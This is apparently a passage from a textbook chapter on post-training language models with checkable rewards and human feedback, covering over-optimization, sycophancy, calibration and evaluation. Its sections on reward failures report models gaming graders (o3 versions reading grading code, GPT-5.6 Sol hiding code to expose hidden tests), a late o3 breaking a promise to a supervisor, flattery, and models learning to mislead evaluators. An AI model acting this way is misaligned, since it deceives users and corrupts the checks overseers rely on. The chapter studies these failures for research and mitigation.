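The name RLVR comes from Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2024. The institute used the method after instruction tuning and DPO, on mathematics and instruction-following tasks where a program could check the response. In January 2025, DeepSeek applied the method directly to a base model to train R1-Zero, with rewards only for correct answers and the required format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek began training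 the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, with instruction tuning on a few thousand examples and used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness in the last stage.

Olmo 3 Think went through its training stages in the same order as Tülu 3. The table compares the 32-billion-parameter model after DPO with Olmo 3.1 Think, the version that Ettinger and colleagues released after extended reinforcement learning.

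| Test | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 mathematics competition | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| Logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 74.5 | 80.1 |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 34.4 | 68.1 |
| MMLU exam | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| Chat, judged by a model (AlpacaEval 2) | 78.6 | 69.1 |

The score for following precise instructions almost doubled, but the chat score fell by 9.5 points, even though the training included ordinary chat prompts graded by a judge model.

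### How Rufus-Air orders its stages

Chang and colleagues put instruction tuning first because the later rewards depend on it. A program can check answers only if they are in a format it can read, and reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. The later stages are ordered roughly from rewards that are hard to exploit to ones that are easy to exploit, so the model spends less time training on the exploitable ones.

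| Stage after instruction tuning | Source of the reward | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Programs that check final answers | Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Coding | Tests run on the model's code | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Instruction following | Programs and a judge model | Long conversations (Multi-challenge) | 31.1 | 55.8 |
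| General tool use | The final state of a simulated database | Customer service for a shop (Tau2-Retail) | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| Coding with tools | Tests run on the finished work | Real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Web search | A judge model that has the correct answer | Hard-to-find facts (BrowseComp) | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| RLHF | A reward model | Creative writing (Arena-Hard v2) | 38.6 | 53.0 |

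This order doesn't protect earlier gains, since every stage changes the same parameters. The GPQA score fell back to 67.9 after the coding stage, which would erase the whole gain from the reasoning stage. Part of that drop may be noise, since two evaluations of the same model after the next stage gave 71.1 and 73.4. The gain on SWE-bench Verified was also lost, as the finished model scored 65.6, the same as before the stage that targeted that benchmark. Chang and colleagues had ended that stage when its computing budget ran out, because each reward required the model to finish a long task in its own virtual machine.

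The reasoning stage also lowered scores on the 2025 and 2026 AIME by 2.8 and 2.6 points. Each competition has 30 problems, so each drop equals less than one problem, and repeated tests of the same model had differed by 4.6 points.

The instruction-following stage is an exception to the order. It uses a judge model to check the requirements that no program can check, yet it comes before two tool-use stages whose rewards come entirely from programs. Chang and colleagues argue that the model already follows instructions fairly well, so it has little opportunity to fool the judge. They also found that instruction-following training worked better after the reasoning stage than directly after instruction tuning.

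The model could still exploit the judge when the rubric was badly designed. A response normally earned a reward only if it met every listed requirement. When the team also listed optional qualities, about ten items per prompt, the model wrote long, repetitive answers to cover as many as it could. Limiting the rubric to necessary requirements cut the average response from about 5,400 tokens to 3,600. The team didn't test other complete orders of the stages, and it claims only that this one worked.

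### Choosing problems of the right difficulty

For the reasoning stage, Chang and colleagues removed problems that the model solved more than 80% of the time or never solved. They also removed any that GPT-OSS-120B, a strong open model from OpenAI, couldn't solve, because such problems may have a wrong reference answer. During training, the program sampled 1,024 problems for every 256 it needed and kept only those with an average reward above zero and no higher than 0.8. As the model improved, problems that had been too hard began to pass this filter, so the training became harder without a preset schedule.

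Filtering can remove most of the questions, as it did in the search stage. The team started with 36,614 and removed about a quarter because the model could answer them without searching. It then had the model try each remaining question eight times. The model succeeded every time on 31.4% and never on 15.5%. The team kept only the roughly 2,200 questions on which the model succeeded one to three times.

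The coding stage kept problems that the model failed in all four screening attempts. These problems could still be useful in training, where the model wrote 64 solutions to each one. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, four attempts produce at least one correct solution only 4% of the time, but 64 attempts do so 47% of the time.

### Does it add ability or reliability?

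RLVR can reward only solutions the model itself writes, so it may just make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one would solve only A.

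Yang Yue and colleagues found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). On mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained with RLVR did better than their base models when each had one attempt, but worse when each had many. Verma (2026) reaches the same conclusion from runs on one or a few processors, in a chapter of *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* called "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". *MS-TTRL* (2026) lists several methods meant to counter the narrowing, including some that train directly for pass@k.

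However, a large k can make the base model look better than it is. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the hardest problems by hand and found sound reasoning behind most of the base models' successes. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) had a judge model check the reasoning as well as the answer, and by that measure the RLVR model stayed ahead at large k too.

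The length of training may also matter. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a varied set of tasks. It learned to solve some problems that it had failed on every attempt before this training.

The type of reward also matters. Clay and colleagues' experiment with a movie quote showed that all-or-nothing rewards can't teach what a model almost never produces, and they found the same obstacle on the AIME problem above. They then had a judge model give partial credit for each of five steps in the solution. They conclude that the limit comes from all-or-nothing rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself. But they designed this reward by hand for one problem with a known solution, which would be hard to do for thousands of problems. Jiang and colleagues describe another way around the limit, which is to alternate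 reinforcement learning with instruction tuning on the hardest questions.

Some gains don't depend on the reward being correct. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues improved the mathematics scores of certain Qwen models by training them with random rewards. Clay and colleagues explain that random rewards can reinforce answers the model already favors when the set of mathematics prompts is narrow, but make its output more random and weaken its abilities when the set is broad. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that test questions in the training text can also cause such results. They published a version of Olmo 3 trained by RLVR directly from the base model, with overlapping problems removed, so that others could study the method without this uncertainty. A developer can check for the problem by repeating a run with random rewards.

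In Rufus-Air's coding stage, the score on one attempt rose by 7.3 points, while the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose by only 2.3 points, from 85.1% to 87.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from solving problems more reliably. The range of problems the model could solve did not narrow at eight attempts, but the narrowing Yue and colleagues describe appears at much larger numbers of attempts.

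The evidence suggests that short runs with pass-or-fail rewards mainly improve reliability, and that longer runs or partial credit can add new abilities. The distinction matters less on long tasks, where a gain in reliability can amount to a new ability for the user. If a model got each of 100 steps right 90% of the time and could never recover from a mistake, it would finish the whole task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it would finish more than a third of the time.

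### How checkable rewards fail

A program checks only what its developer thought to check. Suppose the tests for a function that recognizes prime numbers try 2, 9, 11 and 15. Code that lists the right outputs for those four numbers would pass. Better tests make this harder. Half of Rufus-Air's coding problems came from a collection whose tests other researchers had repeatedly revised to catch faulty solutions.

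Extra rewards can create new loopholes. In the search stage, Chang and colleagues first gave the model a bonus for answering in the required format. The model learned to earn the bonus by guessing without searching. The team then removed it and gave positive rewards only to responses with at least two successful tool calls. A model could still make two pointless searches and answer from memory, so the team also read samples of its work. Verma describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

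More capable models can target the grader itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several cases. On some tests, versions of OpenAI's o3 from partway through its training searched for the grading program and read it in up to a third of attempts. When the evaluation group METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests it was supposed to pass without seeing.

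As with a reward model, finding these problems requires a different check from the one used in training, and people who read what the model does. Chang and colleagues evaluated the search model with a search engine and a judge they hadn't used in training, and its scores still rose by 3.0 to 5.4 points on three tests.

### Learning to please the grader

A model might learn a trick that works on one test, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards in general. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety research group, call the second tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that tries to help its users whenever the grader rewards what users want.

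The team separated the two by changing what the model believed. It fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented articles and memos stating, for example, that OpenAI's grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones. A second copy read the reverse. If the documents had described only the grader, a model that wanted to please users might have assumed that users shared its taste. To compare the copies, the team used the difference in log odds,

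ln( a / (1 − a) ) − ln( b / (1 − b) ),

where a is how often the model shows a behavior when it believes the grader prefers it, and b is how often it does so when it believes the grader prefers the opposite.

The researchers applied this to four versions of o3 from different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each, covering three coding-style choices and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little, so the later versions hadn't just become more responsive to the documents.

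In another experiment, the documents described a conflict between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when it believed the reverse. The difference in log odds is 4.2. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%, a difference of 0.75. The late version had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so they hadn't taught it to deceive. It became mostly honest only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

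These results come from one training run and from versions that OpenAI didn't release. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. The researchers also can't rule out that some unnoticed difference between the documents favored one side. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and didn't find the effect. This was a single attempt by a participant in a training course, on a much smaller model, but it is a reason not to assume that RLVR always has this result.

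The difference may come from how varied the training was. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues offer a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. With ten kinds of task instead of one, a trick that works on only one kind gets about a tenth as much practice, while a habit of guessing what the grader checks can earn reward on all ten. *Physics of RL* had proposed the same hypothesis from a toy model, in which reward-seeking could prevail even if very rare at the start, provided the training was varied enough. Van der Weij and colleagues tested their framework on real training runs, but its prediction about reward-seeking has not yet been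 tested directly on a large model.

### What is left for human feedback

A program can't tell whether a letter of condolence is kind. Human feedback, or a model trained to stand in for it, is still needed to teach a chat model tone, clarity, good writing and when an answer would do harm. Training on checkable tasks doesn't reliably improve these qualities, as Olmo 3's lower chat score shows. Creative writing remained a weak point for Rufus-Air even after RLHF, and Chang and colleagues haven't yet tried a reward model designed to judge style.

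## What goes wrong when a model is trained for approval

A reward model only predicts what people will approve of, and people sometimes approve of bad answers. RLHF can therefore train the policy to write text that the reward model overrates, or to win real people's approval with flattery, false confidence and convincing mistakes.

### Over-optimization

Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality of a response plus a random error, and the two vary equally. A response that scores 2 points above average will then typically be only 1 point better than average. Selecting for the score still improves quality, but by less than it raises the score. Quality starts to fall when the chat model starts producing responses unlike the ones people compared, such as answers so long that the extra words no longer help. Over-optimization is further training that raises the score while true quality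 falls.

Tracking true quality throughout a run would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of people. This "gold" model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model, using either best-of-N selection or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

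The gold score rose at first and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the team fitted these curves to the gold score R:

best-of-N: R = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · ln d)

The constant a sets how quickly quality improves at first, and b sets how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.3. Under best-of-N, the gold score then peaks at 0.83 when d is 1.67, which means choosing from about 43 responses. Choosing from 22,000 responses raises d to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.30. The team worked out the best-of-N formula from experiments with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

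Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their scores stayed useful for longer. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times made no difference. A larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

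The KL penalty worked like stopping the run early, since the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without it. This makes the penalty a weaker safeguard than it is usually described as being. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Their design also leaves out the error that arises when real labelers prefer an answer that only looks good, because it treats the gold model as right by definition.

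*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, so removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. The paper used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimization either, and may have made it worse.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examined how far a policy should move for a given number of comparisons. In its theory, the possible gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would therefore raise the limit set by the number of comparisons by only about 40%. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model fitted this formula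 closely, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The experiments used best-of-N selection and a reweighting of sampled responses, so the formula still needs testing on policies trained in the usual way. It also needs testing on human preferences.

If the reward keeps rising after people or an independent judge stop preferring the newer versions, the simplest remedy is to go back to the version they liked best. Another is to collect new comparisons of the policy's current responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that this should help, but they didn't test it.

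Developers can also train several reward models and distrust responses on which the models disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024), Thomas Coste and colleagues used a setup like Gao's and found that this nearly eliminated overoptimization in best-of-N selection. It also worked in PPO when they added a small KL penalty. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) because reward models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes, and when they do, their agreement is little evidence that a response is good.

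### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All of them gave warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants sometimes abandoned correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

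Developers can also use these tests as a warning, by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion and measuring how much the answer changes.

To find out whether human feedback was responsible, the team had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations, by 23 features. The team then used a regression to predict from those features which response people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although people also favored truthful responses.

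The team then wrote responses to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

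Best-of-N selection against this reward model reduced some kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning against it increased others. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so pretraining and instruction tuning probably contributed to it.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They used a language model to grade responses in three collections of human preferences, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

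| Claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid claims about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the most common result was a tie. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right, which weakens the simple explanation that raters like flattery. But members of the public who compared chatbots for Chatbot Arena strongly favored agreement with invalid moral claims, while annotators from five countries in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable response. The results therefore depend on who gives the feedback and what they are asked to judge. The team didn't train models on these collections, so it couldn't show how much sycophancy each would cause.

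An AI judge can introduce the same bias. A Claude model asked to write a rubric for "supportiveness" gave credit for validating the user's views and deducted it for challenging them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on rubrics for 20 values, chosen because they seemed likely to favor sycophancy, and other versions on rubrics for the opposite values. The models trained to show the original values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to show the opposites. With randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions.

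### When training makes a model agree more

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when optimization increases agreement with a user's false belief. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/beta), where beta is the strength of the penalty. Agreement therefore increases exactly when this factor is larger, on average, for agreeing answers than for corrections.

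Suppose a user states a false belief and the model has two possible answers. It agrees with a probability of 0.4 and corrects the user with a probability of 0.6, and the reward model gives these answers 1 and 0.5. With a beta of 1, the weights are 0.4 × e¹ = 1.09 and 0.6 × e^0.5 = 0.99, so the probability of agreeing rises to 1.09/2.08, or 0.52. A smaller beta makes the change larger:

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
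|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 0.4 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Corrects | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.01 |

A model that is already confident of the truth is safer. If its starting probability of agreeing were 0.01, it would rise only to 0.016 with a beta of 1.

Training can make agreement more common even when agreeing answers have a lower average reward than corrections. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers get a reward of 0 and the tenth, an unusually charming one, gets 3, while every correction gets 0.5. The agreeing answers average 0.3. With a beta of 10, agreement becomes slightly less common, but with a beta of 1 it becomes more common, because the charming answer gets about 20 times its original weight.

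To see how often real reward models favor agreement, the team took factual questions and added a user's mistaken opinion or challenge. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-N selection then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

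Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing agreement, which is a penalty on answers that agree with a false belief. In the example, the penalty is 0.5, which makes the two rewards equal and leaves the probability of agreeing at 0.4. The team hasn't trained a model with this penalty, so nobody knows whether it would preserve the other benefits of RLHF. The penalty also requires a program that can recognize false beliefs and agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit that program's mistakes. Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman (2024) tested a similar penalty with best-of-N selection, and it reduced sycophancy.

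An easier remedy is to change the reward model's input. Sharma and colleagues inserted a request for truthful answers before each conversation, and the same reward model then selected less sycophantic responses, though it still fell well short of an ideal reward model that always preferred truthful ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative annotators and including enough cases in the data where the user needs correcting, but they haven't tested either.

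### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces an exchange in which a user reported feeling like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful".

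In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Neither account includes an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it remains uncertain how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

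OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test among its release checks and went ahead because of the positive user data, which couldn't show whether users liked the model for the wrong reasons.

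OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, then spent about a day restoring the previous version. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some updates early, and treat problems with honesty or personality as grounds for stopping a release even when user trials look good.

Thumbs ratings may be especially risky because the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters favor answers that match their own beliefs, so feedback from the user should produce more sycophancy than feedback from someone else. The high Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is consistent with this, but nobody has tested the idea directly.

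Memory can add to the problem without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. A profile of a different person had little effect.

### Convincing but wrong answers

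When people can't easily check an answer, training for approval can make the model more persuasive without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. For the questions, the team tried a reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, as a stand-in for human checking.

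The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. They had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes for each program, and earned more for correct judgments. A false positive is a wrong answer that an evaluator accepted.

| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
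| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positives, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while accuracy hardly improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have been wrong half the time. The evaluators did only slightly better than that at first, and did worse after the model was trained with the specific reward.

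The trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence, picked quotations that supported its choice, and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the simple tests people tend to write. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

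These evaluators worked under time pressure, so the error rates don't apply to every kind of human feedback. The results don't show that the models intended to deceive anyone. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the original reward was the cause. A method that can detect deliberately planted bad behavior from a model's internal activity did little better than chance on these models.

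*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in a simulated shopping assistant. After RLHF, more than 80% of its responses got the top satisfaction rating, but it also made more unverified claims and more misleading statements that were literally true.

A developer should be suspicious when approval rises but ratings from experts who have plenty of time do not. Reading a few samples may not reveal the problem, because the same answers can fool the developer too.

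One remedy is to ask for feedback after the consequences are known. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained a shopping assistant using a language model as the customer. With ordinary feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while the customer's real benefit fell below zero, so the customer would have done better to buy nothing. The assistant learned to say that televisions had a feature they lacked. When the simulated customer saw whether the purchase met its needs before giving feedback, satisfaction and benefit rose together. The method also did better in a study with human participants, but it works only where someone can predict the outcome of advice reasonably well.

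Another remedy is to give evaluators more help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue for opposing answers to questions from the same reading test that Wen's team used. People who couldn't see the passage chose correctly 88% of the time when they read the debate, compared with 60% without it. Developers could collect feedback this way, but the study didn't train a chat model on these judgments.

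### Less varied answers

A prompt such as "write a poem about the sea" has many good answers, but reinforcement learning tends to favor a few of them. Suppose two poems are equally good and equally likely, but the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher. With InstructGPT's beta of 0.02, the best policy multiplies that poem's odds by e⁵, or about 148, so it would choose that poem over the other 99% of the time. Real training stops well short of the best policy but moves toward it.

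In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Robert Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with instruction tuning alone. RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar inputs, but their answers to any one prompt were much less varied. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2023) found that essays people wrote with InstructGPT's help resembled each other more than essays people wrote alone, while help from the original GPT-3 had no such effect. The added similarity came mainly from the text InstructGPT contributed.

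Different companies' models can also converge on the same ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Shared training text could explain part of this similarity, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

Training may make a model's answers less varied partly because people like familiar text. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Jiayi Zhang and colleagues found that when two responses were equally correct, raters tended to prefer the one a base model considered more probable. They also found that asking a model for several answers along with their probabilities, with no further training, made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one answer at a time. Much of the variety therefore survives training, even though ordinary prompts don't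 bring it out.

Developers can also change the training pairs. In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), Jack Lanchantin and colleagues chose rare but good responses as the preferred ones and common but worse responses as the rejected ones. Their models wrote much more varied stories of about the same quality. Developers can detect the problem early by generating many answers to the same open-ended prompt and measuring how similar they are.

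### Poorer calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% should be correct. The GPT-4 report shows that the base model was very well calibrated on a set of exam questions, with an average gap of 0.007 between confidence and accuracy. After the later training, the gap was 0.074, about ten times as large.

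The same formula that increases agreement can also make a model overconfident. Suppose a base model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B 0.3, and on questions like this A is right 70% of the time. If the reward model scores A one point higher than B, the best policy with a beta of 0.5 gives A a probability of 0.95. The model still picks A and is still right 70% of the time, but its confidence has risen to 95%.

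Jixuan Leng and colleagues also showed in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) that reward models tended to give higher scores to responses that stated high confidence, whether or not the answers were good. Correcting this bias during PPO improved calibration without much loss of performance.

Parris (2026), in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*, argues that a single reward score combines different complaints. A low score doesn't show whether people disliked an answer because it was false or because its admission of doubt interrupted the conversation, so training may discourage admissions of doubt along with false answers. Parris proposes a separate reward for admitting uncertainty but hasn't tested it.

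Where a program can check the answer, developers can reward accurate confidence directly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues had models state a confidence q along with each answer. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0, and the reward was that score minus the squared difference between the score and q. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while stating 1 earns only 0.40. This training greatly improved calibration with no loss of accuracy. The method is harder to apply to ordinary chat, where programs often can't check whether an answer is right.

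### Can better feedback fix these flaws?

Some researchers think the flaws are inherent in human approval. Shapira and colleagues describe sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences that even a perfectly accurate reward model would reproduce. Some ratings may not express real preferences. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

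The differences between datasets are evidence against a fixed human taste for flattery. Such a taste alone would have led Community Alignment's annotators to favor agreement with invalid moral claims, but they disfavored it. Reward models also behave better with a simple request for truthfulness, and people judge more accurately when they see a debate.

Whether better data can help depends largely on what raters can notice. Most people can recognize flattery or padding once they know to look for it, so clearer instructions, a better choice of raters and a suitable penalty should reduce these faults. If raters can't find an error in the time they have, collecting more of their judgments will only train the reward model to reproduce the same mistake more precisely. Those raters need more time, better tools or knowledge of the outcome. Where a program can check the answer, it is safer to reward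 correctness than approval.

Over-optimization remains a risk even with excellent raters, because no reward model learns their judgments perfectly. Developers can delay it with more comparisons and larger reward models, but they still have to decide when to stop training. Most of the remedies have worked in small models or on single tasks, and there is little public evidence about how well they work together in a full-sized chat model.

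## Testing the finished model

A finished chat model needs different tests from the ones that guided its training, because it may have learned to earn the reward without otherwise improving. Developers usually have people or other models compare its answers with another model's, and they also test it on questions with known answers. InstructGPT's evaluation, which did both, is still a good example.

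### InstructGPT's evaluation

Ouyang and colleagues divided their data by customer, so the test prompts came from people whose prompts were not in the training set. Labelers compared each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, the 175-billion-parameter model with only instruction tuning. The team chose this baseline because it ranked near the middle, whereas one that almost always lost would have made the better models hard to tell apart.

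Prompts written for InstructGPT put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the team repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, with similar results. To make the comparison fairer still, the team also tested GPT-3 with worked examples placed before each prompt. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for good examples, and the team kept the set with the highest reward-model score.

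Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, give or take 3 points, and to GPT-3 with example prompts 71% of the time, give or take 4. These margins are 95% confidence intervals. For a win rate p measured on n independent comparisons, the margin is about

1.96 · √( p(1 − p)/n ),

so a margin of 3 points at 85% corresponds to about 540 comparisons. Halving it would take four times as many. Comparisons by the same labeler aren't fully independent, so this formula can understate the uncertainty.

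Labelers even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. For these customers' requests, the later training improved responses more than the additional size did.

On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic output than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but was no less toxic without that instruction. The version with only instruction tuning was the least toxic, but labelers liked its responses least, possibly because many were very short or broken.

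To measure bias, the team compared the probabilities a model gave to paired sentences, assuming that an unbiased model would give both the same probability. InstructGPT did not improve significantly on GPT-3. When prompted to be respectful, it moved further from equal probabilities, but it seemed to favor one sentence more strongly whether or not that sentence matched a stereotype, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was bias.

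A preference shows only which answer the labelers liked better under their instructions. They hadn't written the prompts and couldn't see how customers would use the answers. At first the team asked them whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because answering it took too much speculation about how the output would be used.

An answer that labelers prefer can also be bad. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, GPT-3 gave a rambling answer about enlightenment and "smelly feet". Given the same question, InstructGPT wrote a fluent paragraph of theories, including one that eating a sock helps the brain leave its meditative state. A labeler might well prefer InstructGPT's answer, even though both left the question's false premise uncorrected.

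### Voting arenas

Public arenas collect preferences from far more people. In Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor writes a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for one model, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it.

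Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, as in reward-model training, but gives one score to each chat model instead of each answer. On the usual scale,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)),

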